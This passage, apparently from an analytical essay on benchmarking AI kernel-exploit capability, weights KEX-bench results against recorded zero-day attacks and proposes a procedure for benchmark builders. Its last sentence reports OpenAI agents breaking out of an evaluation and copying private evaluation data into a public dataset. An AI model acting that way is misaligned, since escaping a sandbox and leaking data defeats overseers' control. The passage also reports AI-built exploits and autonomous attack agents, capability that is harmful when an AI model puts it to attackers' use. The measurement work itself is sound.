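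| Component | Tasks solved | Success rate | Share of kernelCTF bugs | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netfilter | 5 of 12 | 42% | 34% | 14 points |
| Other networking | 2 of 4 | 50% | 50% | 25 points |
| BPF | 3 of 4 | 75% | 7% | 5 points |
| Other mainline code | 4 of 5 | 80% | 9% | 7 points |

The unrounded contributions add up to 52%, against a raw score of 56% (14 of 25). The adjustment is small, but the result depends heavily on the "other networking" row, which has half the weight and only four tasks, all in traffic control. One more success there would have raised the total to 64%.

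### KEX-bench weighted to the recorded attacks

With the Windows tasks included, the same combination solved 15 of 45 tasks, or 33%. That figure depends on the benchmark's mix of 25 Linux and 20 Windows tasks. The 23 kernel bugs with root-cause analyses (RCAs) have a different mix, and 13 of them are in code that KEX-bench does not test.

| Stratum | RCAs | Share | KEX-bench success rate | Contribution |
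|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux, mainline code | 3 | 13% | 56% (14 of 25) | 7 points |
| Windows | 7 | 30% | 5% (1 of 20) | 2 points |
| Linux, vendor code | 8 | 35% | Not tested | 0 to 35 points |
| Apple | 5 | 22% | Not tested | 0 to 22 points |

For the lower bound, suppose that the agent would fail on every untested bug:

(3/23 × 0.56) + (7/23 × 0.05) = 0.073 + 0.015 = 0.088, or about 9%.

For the upper bound, suppose that it would succeed on all 13:

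0.088 + 13/23 = 0.088 + 0.565 = 0.653, or about 65%.

The weights are provisional because they depend on the RCA count, which is itself provisional. Including the two Windows font-driver bugs would bring that count to 25 and change the range to 9–61%. The weights also reflect any detection bias in the record. For example, if Windows cases were twice as likely as the others to enter the record, correcting for that would give a range of 10–76%.

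This calculation illustrates a method. It doesn't estimate how many of the attacks Opus 4.6 could have carried out, because the sum counts every success equally, even though the Linux and Windows tasks differ in their tools and in the primitives they require.

None of the successes is a complete takeover, either. Opus 4.6 obtained a primitive in more than half of KEX-bench's Linux tasks, but *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model's success rate at developing exploits on its own was near 0% in Anthropic's internal tests.

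Each task ran only once, so chance adds further uncertainty. The exact 95% intervals are 35–76% for the Linux rate and 0.1–25% for the Windows rate. Using the low ends of both intervals for the lower bound and the high ends for the upper bound widens the range to about 5–74%. When given a sample program, the agent solved 23 of the Linux tasks and eight of the Windows ones, which raises the range to 24–81%.

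### Why weights cannot fill an empty stratum

Reweighting can correct for a stratum with too many or too few tasks, but not for one with no tasks, because that stratum has no success rate to weight. The bounds are 57 points apart because the 13 untested bugs make up 57% of the reference data.

Two shortcuts hide the gap without adding any information. One is to drop the untested bugs and rescale the weights of the other ten, which gives 20%. This assumes the agent would do as well on phone drivers and Apple's kernels as it does on average across the tested strata. The other is to count every untested bug as a failure and report 9% as the score. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026) never records a missing outcome as zero in its own comparisons.

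Only new tasks in the empty strata can narrow the range. Tasks for the Adreno and Mali graphics drivers would cover five of the 13 bugs and reduce the range from 57 points to 35, although the new success rates would have their own sampling error.

The range also depends on how finely the strata are divided. The calculation above applies KEX-bench's overall Linux rate to three bugs in Binder, Unix sockets and epoll, but the benchmark has no tasks in those components. If a stratum counts as tested only when the component matches, those three bugs also become untested, and the range widens to 1.5–71%.

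If the same rule is applied to Windows, the range becomes 0–74%. Six of the seven Windows bugs are in win32k, CLFS or the streaming drivers. Opus 4.6 solved none of KEX-bench's 12 tasks in those components, and its one Windows success was in an unrelated driver. The seventh bug is in a component for which the benchmark has no tasks.

However, these zeros are weak evidence. KEX-bench has only two win32k tasks, and failing both is compatible with a true success rate of up to 78% at 95% confidence. Failing all six streaming driver tasks is compatible with a rate of up to 39%. Narrower categories match the attacks more closely but contain too few tasks to measure a success rate, so a benchmark of this size supports a breakdown by platform much better than one by component.

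### Matching components does not match difficulty

Two bugs in the same stratum can differ so much in difficulty that a success rate on one would be a poor guide to the other. CVE-2023-4004 and CVE-2024-1085 are both use-after-frees in netfilter, and KEX-bench includes a task for each in which the agent must leak the kernel's address. Opus 4.6 succeeded on CVE-2024-1085 without a sample program. All 11 combinations of agent and model failed on CVE-2023-4004, even with a sample program. Opus 4.6 could trigger that bug reliably, but it used up its 200 tool calls without turning the fault into a leak.

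Weighting by component would let success on one bug count towards another in the same component. For example, the Windows bugs CVE-2023-29360 and CVE-2023-36802 are in the same streaming driver, but only CVE-2023-36802 is among the confirmed zero-days. Without a sample program, one combination solved CVE-2023-29360, while several crashed the kernel with CVE-2023-36802 and none got further.

Jang and colleagues found that agents did best when the path from triggering the bug to the required primitive was short. The unsolved Windows bugs needed exact timing, a precise memory layout or several preparatory steps. A benchmark could record these features for each task and use them as further strata. The attack records can't always provide matching weights, because few of them describe the exploit.

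### The case against using past attacks as the standard

Another objection is that past attacks reflect how much work exploits took people to develop and which targets those people wanted. Stone, for example, partly attributed attackers' preference for graphics drivers to the work of maintaining separate exploits for many different phone kernels. If an agent can adapt an exploit to each phone with little work, graphics drivers lose some of their advantage and mainline bugs become more attractive. A benchmark matched closely to the attacks of 2021 would then test for outdated choices of target.

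There is good evidence that AI has reduced the work needed to write exploits. Carlini and colleagues gave Claude Mythos Preview a list of 100 known Linux memory-corruption bugs from 2024 and 2025. The model selected 40 that looked exploitable and tried to write a privilege-escalation exploit for each, succeeding more than half the time. It also produced nearly a dozen Linux exploits that chained two to four vulnerabilities it had found itself. Chaining matters for the comparison because a bug that gives an attacker only one limited capability may be worthless alone but useful if the attacker can easily find the other bugs needed.

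After several thousand scans of the Linux source code, the model had found many bugs that an attacker could trigger remotely but had not managed to exploit any of them. The two Linux exploits that Carlini and colleagues describe in full need network-administration privileges, which ordinary users don't have on most hardened machines.

Windows provides more direct evidence that the choice of bugs could change. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 21 Windows kernel bugs that Microsoft patched in January and February 2026. The models received what an attacker would have on the day of the patch, including the old and new binaries and Microsoft's short advisory. Mythos Preview triggered 18 of the bugs and turned eight into complete exploits that gave an ordinary user full control. Together, the eight cost $15,700, or about $2,000 each.

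Microsoft had rated exploitation "less likely" or "unlikely" for 14 of the 21 bugs. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14, compared with five of the other seven, so the ratings did not usefully predict which bugs it could trigger. At least one of its eight complete exploits used a bug rated "unlikely". Xiao and colleagues note that Microsoft's ratings are calibrated to human researchers, and the same is true of any reference distribution built from past attacks.

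Finding new bugs has also become easier. In STAR Labs' *When AI Makes 0-Days Feel Like N-Days*, an intern new to the Linux kernel describes using AI to help find a use-after-free in traffic control, then writing an exploit for a hacking contest. The intern still had to correct the AI's reasoning and found that it had clear blind spots. Another researcher had reported the same bug two days before the contest. If separate teams with similar tools keep finding the same bugs, each bug may stay secret for less time, which would make a stockpile of kernel exploits less valuable.

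Attackers have also begun to use these methods. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in May, describes the first zero-day exploit that Google believes an attacker developed with AI. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026), a criminal group had a program that bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular web-based administration tool. The group planned to use it widely, but mistakes in the program probably interfered with that plan. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* suggests that Google's discovery of the exploit may also have prevented the attack.

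This case supports part of the objection. HotHardware's *Google Detects First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit Used by Threat Actors* describes the bug as a trust assumption written into the code, a logic flaw that traditional automated tools might miss. If AI makes such flaws easier to find, attackers may rely less on memory corruption. But the bug was not in a kernel, and a single case can't show how the mix of kernel exploits will change.

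Rediff's *Google Detects First AI-Led Autonomous Cyberattack* (2026) describes a November case in which Google found an exposed server running AI agents that compared software before and after patches, wrote exploits and could launch them without human help. A reference distribution that includes only zero-days would miss N-day attacks of this kind, however closely it followed the kernel records.

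### What the record still shows

The best reply to the objection is that cheaper exploits change the cost of an attack more than its value. A surveillance vendor's customer still wants the messages on a particular phone, and a ransomware group still needs control of a company's machines. Charrier and colleagues found that surveillance vendors kept focusing on phones and browsers in 2025, while just over half of the zero-days attributed to state espionage groups were in network-edge and security devices. These choices show which systems attackers want to break into, and AI doesn't make those systems less useful to them.

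Attackers also still use only a tiny share of the bugs available. Monthly disclosures of vulnerabilities rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, according to Help Net Security, but Google had seen attackers exploit only one in 431 of those disclosed during the year. The true share is higher because some attacks go undetected. Even so, attackers may have no use for a bug that an agent can exploit.

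Some limits apply whether a person or an AI system writes the exploit. For example, an ordinary Android app largely can't reach netfilter. Some shares in a reference distribution should therefore stay accurate longer than others. The shares for platforms and starting privileges are likely to last longest, because they depend on what attackers want and what the system lets them reach. The shares for components are less likely to last, since attackers prefer graphics drivers partly for convenience. The shares for exploitation methods will probably change first.

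A reference distribution built from bugs that AI systems find would reflect researchers' habits instead of attackers', so it would not be a better standard. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory errors partly because tools can confirm them easily and the team had experience exploiting them. Google's analysts found that 50% of AI-discovered vulnerabilities could let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of others, but they attributed most of the difference in severity to where research programmes point their agents.

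A weakness of this reply is that cheap exploits may bring in new attackers with different goals. Charrier and colleagues attributed nine zero-days to financially motivated groups in 2025, up from five in 2024. The AI-developed exploit from May also came from criminals, who chose software they could attack on a large scale. If such groups multiply, even each platform's share of exploited zero-days will shift.

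It therefore makes sense to calculate a score for each of several populations instead of treating one as correct. The following results all come from Opus 4.6's attempts without a sample program.

| Population | Weighted score |
|---|---|
| KEX-bench's own tasks | 33% |
| kernelCTF bugs, 2023–2025 | 52% |
| Kernel bugs with RCAs | 9–65% |
| Windows kernel zero-days of 2025 | 5% |

The Windows figure applies one platform-wide rate to all 16 of that year's kernel zero-days. It is also out of date, because within months Mythos Preview built complete exploits for 8 of 21 Windows bugs, or 38%. The tests differ too much for a direct comparison, but as an illustration, putting 38% into the RCA calculation changes the range to 19–75%. Because the success rates can change within months, builders need to update them more often than the weights.

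### A procedure for benchmark builders

Builders can make these calculations possible for others by taking five steps.

1. State the population. "Real-world kernel exploits" is too vague to compare with anything. A usable description gives the platforms, the dates, the attacker's starting privileges, and whether N-days count, such as "kernel zero-days exploited against Android phones since 2021, starting from an ordinary app". A benchmark meant only to test skill can say so and skip the weighting.

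2. Publish the mix. Each task should have a CVE number, component, cause, effect, code origin and source collection, with totals for both bugs and tasks. KEX-bench already supplies much of this. The source matters because kernelCTF's rewards shape its contents, and because syzbot bugs may not be exploitable at all.

3. Add a set of tasks built from exploited zero-days, and score it separately. The three mainline Linux bugs with RCAs are a natural start because they do not depend on a particular phone chip. The attackers' own exploits are rarely public, so builders may have to write a reference solution to show that a task is solvable. Ten tasks would be a useful minimum: if an agent failed them all, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, and with 20 tasks that limit falls to 14%.

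4. Report results by stratum, with the number of successes and attempts, and list the empty strata. Any weighted score should be a range that allows for them. The agent software should be the same throughout, because it can matter as much as the stratum: with sample programs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 19 of KEX-bench's Linux tasks in Claude Code but only 10 in OpenCode. Repeated runs help too. GPT-5.4 solved anywhere from 8 to 13 of the same 25 tasks in five further runs.

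5. Record when each bug, patch and exploit became public, and compare those dates with each model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data ends.

An overall score can hide a different result on part of a benchmark, as ExploitGym shows. Wang and colleagues report 157 successes for Mythos Preview and 120 for GPT-5.5, but GPT-5.5 led by 22 to 12 on the kernel tasks, which make up 21% of the benchmark. If kernel tasks made up more than about 56% of it and success rates on each type of task stayed the same, GPT-5.5 would rank first overall. Heldt and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared attacking software with repairing it. On average, the agents scored higher at attacking, but in two of the five nonpublic environments they scored higher at repairing.

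Builders who use AI to create tasks also need to check that it doesn't skew the mix of task types. When Jang and colleagues had Opus 4.6 build tasks from published exploits, it reproduced seven of the 12 human-built tasks on leaking an address or controlling the next instruction, but only two of the eight heap tasks. A benchmark expanded this way would have a smaller share of heap tasks, which are closer to what the recorded attackers did.

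Public write-ups are the hardest problem, because tasks built from real attacks are hard to keep out of training data. A zero-day documented well enough to become a task is already public. Only one of KEX-bench's 40 bugs became public after Opus 4.6's knowledge cutoff. The benchmark's targets change, so an agent can't replay an old answer, but it can still draw on training data that explains how the exploit works.

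Newer models may have seen even more relevant material in training. One of the two Linux exploits that Carlini and colleagues explain in full appears to use CVE-2024-53141, which is also the bug in a KEX-bench task. Opus 4.6's training data ended before the explanation appeared in April 2026, but later models may have learned from it. A builder who reruns an old benchmark on a new model should therefore check for new write-ups as well as new patches.

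One solution is to keep adding recent cases. Xiao and colleagues used only bugs patched after the knowledge cutoffs of all the models they tested. A builder who did the same with exploited bugs could collect up to 20 new tasks a year, at recent rates of about 16 Windows kernel zero-days and four Android ones. Each task would be free of this problem only until companies trained models on later data, so the builder would have to report results for old and new bugs separately within each platform. Pooling the platforms would confuse memory with difficulty, because 13 of the 16 results that KEX-bench has for bugs newer than a model's cutoff are on Windows, where the agents did much worse anyway.

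Builders can also test agents on bugs that nobody has written about. Heldt and colleagues used vulnerabilities that they had reported privately and that vendors had not yet patched. For kernels, a builder could also put the mistake behind a known zero-day into different code. Such tasks aren't exact substitutes for recorded attacks, but they can show whether an agent's success on the public version depends on memory. Builders then have to protect the private tasks from the agents themselves. Heldt and colleagues note that in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of an evaluation and copied private evaluation data into a public dataset.
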